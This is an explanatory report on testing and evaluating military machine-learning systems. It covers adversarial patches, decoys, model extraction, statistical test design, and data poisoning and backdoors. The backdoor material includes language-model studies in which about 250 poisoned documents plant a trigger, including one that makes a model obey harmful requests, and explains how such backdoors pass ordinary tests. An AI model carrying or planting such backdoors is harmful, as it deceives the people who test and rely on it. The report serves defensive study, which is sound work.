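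In *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Martinez and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, propose a general method for such tests. They want the red team to examine the software and data links around the model too, and to measure how an attack affects the whole system's task. For example, a patch that hides a lorry in one frame may not matter if the system tracks the lorry through the next hundred. The researchers judge that the defences proposed so far have had limited success.

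### GARD and SABER

DARPA's main programme on the problem was GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception). Because most defences worked only against particular attacks, GARD aimed to develop a theory of models' weaknesses, along with defences against broad categories of attack. According to the programme's web page, *GARD*, its researchers released a platform for repeatable tests of defences (Armory), a toolbox of attacks and defences, and a set of photographs of physical patches.

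DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the GARD programme was due to wind down in the 2024 fiscal year and had passed some tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. It quoted Turek, a DARPA official, as saying GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against physical attacks and noise patterns. That means the best defences available at the time, a much weaker claim than the guarantee in the programme's name. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports that one GARD evaluation tested only patches that researchers had inserted digitally into simulated scenes. GARD's strongest legacy is its shared test tools, which make defences easier to compare.

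DARPA has since turned from building defences to attacking complete systems. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, presented a 24-month plan for a red team that combines physical deception, attacks on models, cyberattacks and electronic warfare. The plan has the team attack a self-driving ground vehicle and then an autonomous drone, in exercises of nine months each. It rates the team by

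*R* = 1 / (*θ*ₚ*P* + *θ*ₜ*T* + *θ*_c*C*)

where *P* is the share of normal performance that the system keeps under attack, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of preparing the attack on a common scale, and the three *θ*s are weights that add up to one. With equal weights, an attack that halves a vehicle's speed, with *T* and *C* at 0.2, scores 3.3. One that cuts the speed by four-fifths but has *T* and *C* at 0.8 scores only 1.7. The measure thus rewards cheap, quick attacks, which an enemy would probably prefer too.

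### Do decoys and jamming matter more?

An army can use dummies, nets, smoke and jamming, so sceptics doubt that computed patterns matter much in war. Serbian forces set out dummy tanks to deceive NATO aircraft in 1999, and Ukraine has used wooden copies of rocket launchers. Dummies work without any knowledge of the model. Suppose that a detector finds 18 of 20 launchers and raises 18 false alarms, so its precision is 50 per cent. If the enemy adds 60 dummies and the detector flags 54 of them, precision falls to 20 per cent. Jamming can be even more effective because it can cut the link that carries the pictures.

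*SABER*, DARPA's web page for the newer programme, supports part of this view. It acknowledges that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and that most tests took place in much more controlled conditions than a battlefield allows. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) also found that a computed camouflage-like pattern was only slightly more effective than similar patterns made without the computation.

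But the lack of a demonstrated attack is weak evidence of safety, because hardly anyone has looked for one. DARPA concludes that the risks to fielded systems "remain largely unknown". Computing a pattern that deceives a model takes skill and some access to a similar model, but each copy then costs little more than the printing and may work against every weapon that uses the same model. An opponent can also combine methods, such as by jamming one sensor and deceiving another.

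On present evidence, the sceptics are probably right that a force will meet dummies and jamming more often than computed patterns. Every test of a recognition model should therefore include dummies and jamming. Computed patterns matter most where many systems use the same model or were built from the same public one. According to RAND, a US research organisation, the advantage in electronic warfare went to the side that noticed sooner when the enemy had defeated its equipment, withdrew it and issued a replacement. That lesson applies to both kinds of deception.

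## How can an opponent corrupt or steal the data and the model?

An opponent who can reach the training data or the model file can do more lasting damage than one who deceives a trained model with, for example, a patch on a car's roof. Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that the model learns something wrong. The opponent may want to make the model worse in general or to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the model's answer when a chosen trigger appears. An opponent may also steal a model to look for its weaknesses or learn what its owner knows.

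### Where an opponent can get in

Developers often take some of their data from the public web. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes how an opponent can exploit this. The pictures in a large public collection may sit on many different websites. When one site's domain name expires, an opponent can buy it and replace the pictures, and anyone who downloads the collection afterwards gets the replacements.

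An opponent can also corrupt the data through the people who label it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that developers of language models often gather data from outside contractors, whom an opponent could infiltrate, although researchers have studied this route less. A bribed labeller of aerial photographs could mark selected tanks "no vehicle", and each false label would look like an ordinary mistake.

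A pretrained model from a public source may already contain a backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe an early experiment, BadNets, in which researchers made a traffic-sign classifier misread signs that carried a simple visual trigger. The backdoor survived when they adapted the model to a new task, so an army cannot assume that further training on its own photographs will remove a backdoor. Other researchers tried to trick users into downloading a tampered language model by giving it a name similar to that of a genuine model. Some files in public model collections have contained ordinary malicious code.

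An opponent can also attack the computers on which developers train and store models. The security company Wiz found flaws in the AI platforms of SAP and Hugging Face that let its researchers reach customers' private files. An insider can do damage without such a flaw. According to Chinese press reports, an intern at the technology company ByteDance sabotaged a model's training by altering code.

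An opponent who hacks a system in service may not need to understand machine learning. Smith and colleagues point out that an intruder could replace the saved model or change the threshold in a configuration file. In the first section's example, raising the vehicle detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 cut its recall from 80 to 50 per cent. An inspector who checked only the model's weights would miss this change because it doesn't alter them. An opponent may also obtain the model from a drone that crashes behind enemy lines.

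Most known cases are researchers' demonstrations or crude attacks. Reese and colleagues ran TrojAI's detection methods on models from public collections and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. This is mildly reassuring, but those methods miss some backdoors, and tests of public models provide little evidence about what a state might do to a military supplier.

### How a backdoor passes a test

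Suppose an opponent slips photographs of tanks with an orange square on the turret, all labelled "no vehicle", into the vehicle detector's training set. The model learns to miss tanks with the square but still recognises other tanks.

Testers then run the backdoored model on 10,000 photographs, 1,000 of which contain a vehicle. A clean model with a recall of 80 per cent finds 800 of them. If no test photograph contains an orange square, the backdoored model can find the same 800 and get the same score. When the enemy later paints orange squares on 50 tanks, a clean model would find about 40 of them, while the backdoored model might find none.

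As with deceptive patches, a larger test of the same kind would hardly help. If orange squares appeared by chance in one photograph in a million, a test of 10,000 photographs would have only a 1 per cent chance of including one. Even then, one extra mistake would lower accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, too little for anyone to notice.

Triggers can also be much harder to see than an orange square. Reese and colleagues describe faint changes spread across a whole picture and colour filters like those on photo-sharing apps. An opponent can also leave the pictures unaltered and mislabel only those that show a particular object, such as a red car. In "clean-label" poisoning, the opponent alters the pictures subtly but leaves their labels correct, so a person who checks the labels finds no errors.

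Ordinary objects make less reliable triggers than added patches. One network built for a 2024 research competition had 16 backdoors. Four used a small added patch, such as a smiling face, and worked at least 92 per cent of the time. Eight used natural objects, such as a fork or a potted plant, and worked between 18 and 43 per cent of the time. The lower rates might still be enough for an enemy that has many vehicles to hide.

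### How many poisoned examples does it take?

Researchers used to describe poisoning by the share of the training data that an opponent controls. If an attack always required the same share, larger models would be harder to poison, because they are trained on more data and the opponent would have to supply more poisoned examples.

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), and the larger ones learned from more text. The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and checked whether the phrase made the finished model write gibberish.

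The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for a 13-billion-parameter one.

The loss formula from the section on training data suggests why the number can matter more than the share. A model's score for a group of similar photographs settles near the share of them that labellers marked "vehicle". For tanks with an orange square, that is

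score = *m* / (*m* + *n*)

where *n* is the number of poisoned photographs and *m* the number of correctly labelled tanks that also have the square. Photographs without the square do not enter into it. If *m* is zero, the score falls towards zero whether the rest of the set holds ten thousand photographs or ten million. But if the opponent had chosen a common marking that appeared on 900 correctly labelled tanks, 100 poisoned photographs would lower the score only to 0.9. The formula assumes that the model has seen enough examples to treat the square as meaningful, which may be why 100 documents were too few in the experiment.

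The researchers found a similar pattern when they adapted an existing language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. In another experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's answers from English to German. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted early in training survives the later training that makes a chatbot safe to use.

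They also did not test image classifiers. Backdoors clearly work in those, and the reasoning behind the formula applies to them too, but the figure of 250 does not. An image model has different inputs, is usually trained on each example many times, and may need more or fewer poisoned images depending on the trigger. In a military training set of 10,000 photographs, 250 poisoned ones would be 2.5 per cent, which careful inspectors have a fair chance of noticing. The finding is more worrying for large pretrained models that armies adapt to their own use, since nobody can inspect everything those models were trained on.

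### What TrojAI and SABER can detect

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started TrojAI in 2020 to help people who receive a finished model without its training data. Its test teams built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Competing research teams wrote programs to identify the models with backdoors, and the testers ran these programs on models the teams had never seen.

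The two methods that worked best were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast but does worse on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's answers to find a small pattern that makes many different pictures receive the same wrong answer. If an unusually small pattern is enough, it may be a trigger.

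The table gives the best trigger-inversion results. AUC is the chance that a program assigns a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen backdoored model than to a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Type of model | Models in each test set | Best AUC in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 100 to 288 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Object detection in images | 144 and 185 | 0.96 and 0.93 |
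| Text analysis | 360 to 504 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Detecting hostile network traffic | 48 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 12 | 1.00 |

The results for object detection, the closest of these tasks to finding vehicles in aerial photographs, are good. But the teams tuned their programs on sample models from each round with known answers. Reese and colleagues report that the programs easily became too specialised and often needed a lot of work to handle a new kind of model. An army that buys one unusual detector has no sample models like these to tune on. The perfect score for language models comes from only 12 models.

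Backdoors are probably also much rarer in practice than in TrojAI's tests, so a larger share of alarms would be false, as with rare targets. If one model in a thousand has a backdoor, and a program catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean models, fewer than one in 100 of its alarms will be correct. False alarms were a persistent problem in TrojAI, partly because clean models can rely on accidental cues, like the mud tracks in the earlier example. An opponent could exploit those cues too.

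A backdoor that works only some of the time can be harder to find. In one language-model round, four programs ranked the original models perfectly, but their results varied widely on models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst program did about as well as guessing. The drop was smaller in a question-answering round, where most programs' AUC fell by less than 0.05.

Removing a backdoor remains unsolved. TrojAI rated attempts with a score called fidelity:

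fidelity = (share of the attack's success removed) × (share of normal accuracy kept)

In one test on image classifiers, the best method against backdoors cut the attack's success rate to 7 per cent while accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at 96 per cent. Reese and colleagues give the method's fidelity as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another. Its developers had trained it on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them with backdoors, so they knew what kind of attack to expect. A simpler method, which deletes some of a model's weights, left clean models with an accuracy of only 51 per cent, so using it as a precaution may ruin a model that has no backdoor.

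DARPA's SABER programme, described in the previous section, attacks whole vehicles and drones instead of inspecting models. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will get different amounts of information about the system it attacks, so that the programme can examine how much each level of access helps an attacker. The findings would help armies decide which details most need protection. According to AFCEA, four months of planning come before the exercises. In February 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for the programme. These sources describe plans and spending, so they do not yet show how vulnerable fielded systems are.

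### What a stolen model gives away

Model extraction means copying a model by sending it inputs and recording its answers. The two-feature tank detector from the previous section, *z* = 6*a* + 2*b* − 4, shows how little this can take. If the detector reveals its score *p*, an opponent who knows the form of the model can recover *z* from

*z* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

An input with both features at 0 gives *z* = −4. Setting only *a* to 1 gives 2, and setting only *b* to 1 gives −2. The opponent can work out all three numbers in the formula from these three answers. If the detector reveals only "tank" or "not a tank", the opponent needs many more queries to trace the boundary between them. A deep network has millions of weights, so an opponent would normally train a substitute on its answers, which gives only an approximate copy. An opponent who captures a device may not need to do any of this,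 because the device contains the exact weights.

A model can also leak information about the data it learned from. Membership inference tests whether a particular picture was in the training set, for example by checking whether the model is unusually confident about it. Model inversion tries to reconstruct what the training pictures looked like. The opponent starts with an arbitrary picture and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise the score for "tank":

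new pixel = old pixel + (step size × slope of the score)

Reconstructing a training image is much like training a model, except that the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. The result often looks like noise, so attackers add a second model that steers it towards realistic images. From successful reconstructions, an enemy could learn which of its vehicles the other side has photographed, and perhaps from what angle.

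Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), including SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, tried to measure this leakage in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*. Their software reconstructs pictures from a model, has other models describe and classify them, and uses the pictures to help train a copy. They tested it on a classifier for five types of military vehicle, including tanks and self-propelled artillery. In a second run, they tuned the attack tools on the classifier's own training data to simulate a very well-informed opponent.

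| Measure | What it counts | Standard tools | Tuned tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality loss | Reconstructions that a separately trained classifier puts in the right class | 100% | 97% |
| Feature loss | Reconstructions whose written descriptions point to the right class | 15% | 28% |
| Label loss | Reconstructions that an image-and-text model puts in the right class | 26% | 33% |
| Model-stealing loss | Original training pictures that the copy classifies correctly | 23% | 26% |
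| Average | | 41% | 46% |

The researchers call any average below 55 per cent low risk. Most of the average comes from the first measure, which is high partly because the software kept only reconstructions that the target model had classified correctly. Without that measure, the averages would be 21 and 29 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing among five equally common classes. The standard tools therefore extracted almost nothing that these measures could detect.

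That result may not hold for a more accurate classifier. This one was right on only about 70 per cent of its test pictures, which Shumaker and colleagues think explains the low leakage. A network of the same design that classified everyday pictures was about 95 per cent accurate in testing and had a leakage score of 69 per cent, which they count as high risk. An army that makes its model more accurate may therefore reveal more about its training data if an opponent obtains the model. The measures also concern types of vehicle, not individual photographs, so an opponent might still recover a sensitive photograph even when the score is low.

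Owners can make theft harder by hiding confidence scores, limiting queries and encrypting the model on the device. Encryption helps less against an enemy who has a working drone and time to study it, because the drone has to decrypt the model to use it.

### Retraining on data the enemy can influence

An army at war has good reason to retrain its models on recent footage, as Project Maven's team did for Ukraine. But much of that footage shows the enemy, who can choose what the cameras record.

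An enemy could corrupt the training data without hacking anything or falsifying any labels. For a month, it could have civilian lorries with striped tarpaulins drive past the drones that collect the data. Labellers would correctly mark the lorries as civilian, and the retrained model would learn to associate striped tarpaulins with harmless vehicles. The enemy could then hide rocket launchers under the same tarpaulins.

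The risk grows if a system uses its own confident answers as labels for the next round of training. A patch that hides a truck from today's model would then also produce a training picture of a truck labelled "no vehicle". Several such pictures could make the error persist in later models. Reese and colleagues cite a civilian parallel in which spammers adapted their messages to gradually shift what Gmail's filter treated as spam.

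Without retraining, soldiers would have a model that no longer matches conditions in the war. A reasonable compromise is to retrain first on new pictures whose labels someone has confirmed by other means, and to be suspicious of a sudden run of pictures showing similar enemy vehicles. These checks slow retraining, and the labels for some enemy vehicles will never be confirmed.

### Safeguards and their limits

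If an army records the origin of each picture, it can remove everything that came from a source it no longer trusts. It must then retrain the model, because deleting a picture from the archive does not remove its effect on the weights. But the army cannot tell from even good records which source to distrust; the pictures of the striped lorries, for example, would have come from its own drones.

A digital signature on a dataset or model file shows whether anyone has changed it since a known person signed it. Changing even one pixel makes the check fail. The check would expose an opponent who bought an expired domain and swapped the pictures after the signing, or who replaced the model on a drone. It would not detect data that was poisoned before the signing. Signatures should also cover configuration files, because an opponent could change the threshold set in them.

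Developers can inspect new data before they train on it. If 250 of 100,000 new pictures are poisoned and inspectors check a random 1,000, they can expect to find two or three poisoned pictures, with about an 8 per cent chance of finding none. If the 250 are spread among ten million pictures, the chance that a check of the same size finds none rises to about 97.5 per cent. Random checks therefore become less useful as the archive grows, if a near-constant number of poisoned examples is enough to corrupt image models too. Inspectors may also fail to recognise the poisoned pictures they check, because clean-label poisoning is designed to look normal.

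Developers can narrow the search by running an earlier version of the model on the new training pictures and checking every case where it disagrees with the label. A model that learned about tanks before the attack would probably flag most tanks with orange squares, so the false "no vehicle" labels would stand out. The comparison fails if the earlier version has the same backdoor, and it would not catch the striped lorries, because the old model agrees with their labels. It also becomes slow when the army most needs to retrain, because after the first snowfall an outdated model will disagree with thousands of correct labels.

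## How much testing is enough?

How much testing is enough depends on how low a failure rate an army wants to prove and in how many conditions. Statistics can show what a test result proves, but how much risk to accept is a separate decision. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of the National Academies' study for the Air Force, reports that an official from the Pentagon's operational test office said the office's proven test designs were insufficient for AI and that it had no equally proven replacements.

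### What a clean test proves

If a model fails on a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers usually rule out any failure rate that would make such a clean result less than 5 per cent likely. Setting the chance to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/*n*

because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. So 300 clean trials show that the rate is below about 1 in 100, and 3,000 show that it is below 1 in 1,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and testers would then need 4,700 trials to make the same claim.

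A model that fails on average once in 1,000 cases will still pass 3,000 trials without a failure about one time in 20. A model that fails once in 3,000 cases, a third of the permitted rate, has only a 37 per cent chance of passing the same test. A test of 10,500 trials that allows up to five failures gives equally strong evidence that a model meets the once-in-1,000 limit, and the better model would pass it about 86 per cent of the time.

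Only trials that could have produced the failure count towards *n*. Testers need 3,000 photographs with vehicles in them to put an upper limit on the rate of missed vehicles, and another 3,000 without vehicles to do the same for false alarms.

### Two hundred images from ten flights

Most recognition models fail too often for a clean test, so testers report a percentage with a margin of error. For a measured accuracy *a* on *n* independent images, the 95 per cent margin is roughly

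1.96 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*)

A model that gets 92 per cent of 200 images right has a margin of error of 3.8 percentage points, so its true accuracy probably lies between 88 and 96 per cent. Halving the margin takes four times as many images.

The margin is too narrow if the 200 images come from ten flights of 20 images each. Images from one flight share the same light, ground and often the same vehicles, so the model tends to get them right or wrong together. Statisticians describe this with a number *ρ*, which is 0 if results within a flight are no more alike than results from different flights, and 1 if every image from a flight gives the same result. With *m* images per flight,

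effective number of images = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

| *ρ* | Effective number of images | Margin around 92% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | ± 4 points |
| 0.2 | 42 | ± 8 points |
| 0.5 | 19 | ± 12 points |
| 1 | 10 | ± 17 points |

The last two margins would extend above 100 per cent, which is impossible. A better formula for small samples gives a range of about 72 to 98 per cent when *ρ* is 0.5.

Taking more images on the same ten flights hardly helps. With *ρ* at 0.5, even 2,000 images from those flights provide only as much information as 20 independent images. Testers should therefore report the number of flights as well as the number of images, and spend their money on more flights. Brown and colleagues add that a larger test reduces random variation in the result, but reducing bias requires a more varied test.

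### Sixty combinations of conditions

An overall result can hide a weakness in rare conditions, as the detector's 80 per cent recall hid its failures in snow. Suppose a commander wants separate results for every combination of five terrains, four seasons and three sensors, which makes 60 combinations. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 trials without a failure for each combination, or 180,000 in total. Measuring an accuracy of about 92 per cent to within four percentage points for each combination takes about 10,600 independent images in total.

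If testers instead spread 3,000 trials evenly over the 60 combinations, each gets 50. Even if none of the 3,000 trials fails, the failure rate in any one combination could still be as high as about 6 per cent. Even if each combination got 3,000 trials, some of the 60 results would be wrong by chance. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000 everywhere, about three combinations would still show no failures.

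Combinatorial testing reduces the number of combinations. Instead of testing all 60, testers choose a set in which every pair of conditions appears at least once. Twenty are enough here, using the sensor shown in each cell:

| Terrain | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | Camera | Infrared | Radar | Camera |
| Forest | Infrared | Radar | Camera | Infrared |
| Farmland | Radar | Camera | Infrared | Radar |
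| Town | Camera | Infrared | Radar | Camera |
| Mountains | Infrared | Radar | Camera | Infrared |

The tests pair every terrain with every season and every sensor, and every season with every sensor. The reduction in the number of tests grows with the number of conditions. The example in the section on training data also included time of day, viewing angle and type of vehicle, which gave 14,400 combinations, but only 100 tests are needed to cover every pair.

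The method assumes that each failure is caused by one condition or two together. A model that fails only on radar images of forests in winter would pass all 20 tests, because the winter forest test uses infrared. Testers can instead cover every group of three conditions, but since the list has only three, that means testing all 60 combinations. The method also reduces only the number of combinations, so each of the 20 still needs 3,000 trials without a failure to prove its failure rate.

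Testers also assume that a result under one set of conditions is a guide to results under similar conditions, which is less safe with learned models. The Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental tests, which engineers run while a system is being built, warns that combinatorial and similar test designs may not capture the full range of a model's behaviour. Engineers know from physics that an aircraft's performance can change abruptly near the speed of sound, so they test there, but no theory predicts where a learned model's behaviour will change abruptly. The guidebook therefore recommends that testers measure average and worst-case performance separately, and search for the worst cases by using each result to choose the next test.

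An army needs both this kind of search and a fixed test plan. The search can find failures that the plan misses, but its results don't give a failure rate. If a search finds 40 failures in 1,000 attempts, that doesn't mean the model fails 4 per cent of the time in use, because the search deliberately looked for cases where the model would fail.

### How a test set wears out

A hidden test set becomes less informative each time developers use its results to choose a model. Suppose a contractor submits 20 versions of a model, all with a true accuracy of 90 per cent, and the testers score each on the same 200 images. Luck moves each score by about two percentage points. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best of the 20 will score about 94 per cent on average, but it would score only about 90 per cent on new images. Related versions tend to make the same mistakes, so the overestimate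 is usually smaller, but it grows if developers use each result to design the next version.

A larger test set can be reused more times before its scores become misleading. With 20,000 independent images, the best of the 20 versions would gain only about 0.4 points by luck. This is one reason the Pentagon, in its manual on operational tests, expects the independent test set to grow.

Once developers have received a test set, Brown and colleagues consider it no longer fit for testing and recommend a completely new one for the next milestone. Testers can use a set for longer if they run the delivered model themselves, or if they give developers the images without labels and score the answers. Brown and colleagues also suggest asking developers to predict the model's score before the test. If the model does much worse than predicted, it may have fitted accidental details of its training data.

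Faster testing makes a test set unreliable sooner. The National Academies report that one developer working on Project Maven cut the time needed to evaluate a model from months to hours, which let suppliers improve their models quickly against withheld data. But a supplier who gets a score every few hours can fit a model so closely to the test set within a week that the scores no longer show how it performs on new data. With slower testing, the same set could last for years. Testers can keep one set for frequent feedback and another for the final decision, and show developers no results from the second until that decision.

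### Butler and Finelli's argument

Some tasks require failure rates so low that no practical number of trials can prove them. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, makes the classic case for this. It considers a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions, or about once in ten billion hours. Testers would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

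Butler and Finelli then examined two ways around the problem. The first was to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs. In one program, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98 per cent to 0.08 per cent over the first six versions. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required failure rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Extrapolation is even less safe for a learned model, because retraining can introduce new mistakes while it corrects old ones.

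The second was to run several separately written programs and use the majority output, so that a faulty program would be outvoted. This achieves the calculated reliability only if the programs fail independently, which experiments cannot confirm at such low failure rates.

The researchers studied software for real-time control, but their calculation treats the program as a closed box, so it also applies to a learned model. Later work on software reliability is broadly consistent with their result. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

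Most target recognition is far from this limit, since a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is demanding but testable. Warning of nuclear attack is much closer to it. The model in the earlier example checked for an attack once a minute and raised a false alarm once in a million checks. Proving that rate would take three million checks without a false alarm, or 5.7 years. Proving a rate of one per century would take 300 years.

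Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive few inputs and can process each one quickly. If a system gets one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time for even their extreme requirement falls to 1.3 years. But they point out that someone must also establish the right answer to each test. For a model that judges a few satellite images a day, that would take billions of independent images with confirmed labels, which no army has.

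### Simulation, components and limits on use

Engineers who accept this argument still have to decide whether to field a system, so they combine tests with other evidence. Simulation lets them run more trials. The Missile Defense Agency, for example, uses both simulation and real hardware to design and test missile defences. Testers first run the same cases live and in the simulator. If the results agree, they use the simulator for cases they cannot stage live.

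The number of live trials limits how much simulated testing can show. If 300 live trials reveal no failure that the simulator missed, the 3/*n* rule still allows for such failures in up to 1 per cent of real cases, and more simulated runs would not lower that figure.

Testing components separately can also reduce the number of trials needed. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks the learned model and switches to a simpler, more dependable one when the learned model appears unreliable. Suppose the learned model fails in 1 case in 100, the monitor misses 1 in 100 of those failures, and the simpler model never fails. The whole system then fails in 1 case in 10,000. Showing that rate directly takes 30,000 trials without a failure, while showing a rate of 1 in 100 for the learned model and for the monitor seems to take only 300 trials each.

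The saving depends on how testers obtain the monitor's 300 trials. Each must be a case in which the model really failed, and at one failure per 100 cases, collecting 300 takes about 30,000 trials. If testers use artificial faults instead, they assume that the monitor will catch real ones equally well. But the model and the monitor may both fail in the same conditions, such as snow. If the monitor missed half of the model's failures, the system would fail in 1 case in 200. The guidebook also recommends that testers check that the switch to the backup happens in time and, where the backup is a person, that fatigue and slow reactions do not prevent it.

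An army has less to prove if it limits where a model can be used. If it approves the model for only six of the 60 combinations, it needs 18,000 clean trials instead of 180,000. This is the most dependable of the three replies because the army claims only what its evidence supports. It works only while operators know the limits and keep to them, which is hardest when the war moves somewhere the model hasn't been tested.

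### What the main reviews say is missing

Three sets of recommendations deal with these problems in the US armed forces. The National Academies wrote for the Air Force in 2023. The Pentagon published its developmental test guidebook in February 2025, and CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, followed in March. All three want testers involved from the start of development and want measures of performance that reflect the mission. They also rely on simulation that someone has checked. Their lists of gaps differ:

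| Source | Ranges and simulation | Data | Staff and methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies | The Air Force lacks the simulation systems, synthetic environments and computing power it needs | The Air Force does not track, curate and store its data well enough for developers and testers to use it | Nobody knows who has AI testing skills, and the service cannot train enough people within five years |
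| Department of Defense | Automated searches for failures need an approved simulator | Programmes may lack enough relevant data, suitable labels or the contractual right to see the data | Testing of generative AI is in its infancy, and methods for judging teams of people and machines are incomplete |
| CNAS | Programmes need shared, checked simulators instead of separate improvised ones | Contracts should require suppliers to disclose which parts of a system use AI | Testers need principles such as "equitability" turned into something they can measure |

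The National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023) gives the most specific account of the test ranges. Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, home of the Air Force's main unit for AI tests, charges programmes for using its ranges. This suits tests planned long in advance better than an urgent test of a new model. The report recommends a senior official with authority over AI testing, dedicated red teams and separate test environments for AI-enabled weapons.

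In 2023 the National Academies found no formal Pentagon-wide guidance on testing AI. The Department of Defense has since narrowed that gap by issuing the manual on operational tests, the developmental guidebook and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). But guidance does not provide test ranges or trained staff, which take longer to develop.

The reviews differ most in what they warn against. The National Academies worry about delay, so they want flexible requirements and a "more risk-tolerant" test culture. They describe a case in which a late flight test held up testing of an AI component. The guidebook puts more weight on rare, severe failures that an average conceals. At the launch of the CNAS report, Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, warned that competition with China could lead the department to cut testing short, according to Air & Space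 Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. Flexible requirements make sense for software that sorts images for an analyst, but they are much harder to defend for a weapon, because a strike on the wrong target may be the first sign that testing was inadequate.

### What error rate is acceptable?

The National Academies say that how much testing is enough always depends on context, including urgency, the risks of acting and of waiting, and how much risk the users will accept. A commander can at least start from the number of uses. If recognition errors sent 1 in 1,000 of the 13,000 strikes on Iran to the wrong object, there would be 13 such strikes. To expect no more than one, the error rate would have to be at most 1 in 13,000, and it would take about 39,000 trials without such an error to show that.

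Requirements that limit one kind of error should also limit the other. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes a hypothetical chemical weapons detector whose developers are rewarded only for catching attacks. They then train it with such a heavy penalty for missed attacks that false alarms could make it unusable. The official from the operational test office also wanted each programme to define its "intolerable outcomes". For a target recogniser, these might include flagging a marked ambulance as a target, even if the system performs well on average.

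Project Maven had no formal performance requirements for its models, so its team and the operational users agreed on whether each model did well enough compared with the earlier, non-AI methods. Users know what they need, and a model that beats the current method can be worth having even if it is far from perfect. But this agreement excludes the people a false alarm could kill, such as a family in a car, while an analyst may lose only a few seconds to the same kind of error.

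A strong argument for judging machines by human performance is that, if people misidentify more vehicles than a model does, insisting on a near-perfect model leaves the worse method in place. But a good comparison requires a large test. Testers need about 5,000 independent photographs each for the model and the soldiers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a model with 86 per cent accuracy is better than soldiers with 84 per cent. The soldiers should also work at the pace they would in service, with the other evidence they would have there.

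Even a fair comparison with people leaves out the total number of errors and how widely they occur. A model that makes half as many mistakes per target as people do, but lets an army attack ten times as many targets, will produce five times as many mistakes. Every copy of a model also has the same weakness, whereas soldiers' mistakes vary from person to person. Human performance is a reasonable minimum for each important condition, but an army also needs a limit on the total number of errors and on the worst ones.

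## How is a change in conditions detected, and how is a retest run?

Conditions keep changing after a model passes its tests, so an army has to keep checking it in service. The test team for an ordinary weapon can shrink or close once the weapon enters service, but the Department of Defense warns in its guidebook on developmental tests that teams and tools for systems with machine learning will need funding for as long as the system is in use.

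### From record to release

Detecting a change and running a retest both start with a record of each photograph that the vehicle detector examines. The system should store the picture, the score, the threshold, the model version, the sensor, the place and the time. The National Academies want the military to write this record-keeping into the requirements for aircraft and sensors, because developers cannot retrain a model on data that nobody saved in a usable form.

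Saving everything takes a lot of storage. A drone that takes 25 pictures a second, at one megabyte each, produces 90 gigabytes an hour. According to the National Academies, some makers of self-driving cars save data only from moments when the driver and the model disagreed. An army could likewise save the cases in which an analyst overruled the detector, but it would also need a random sample, because the analyst and the detector sometimes agree and are both wrong.

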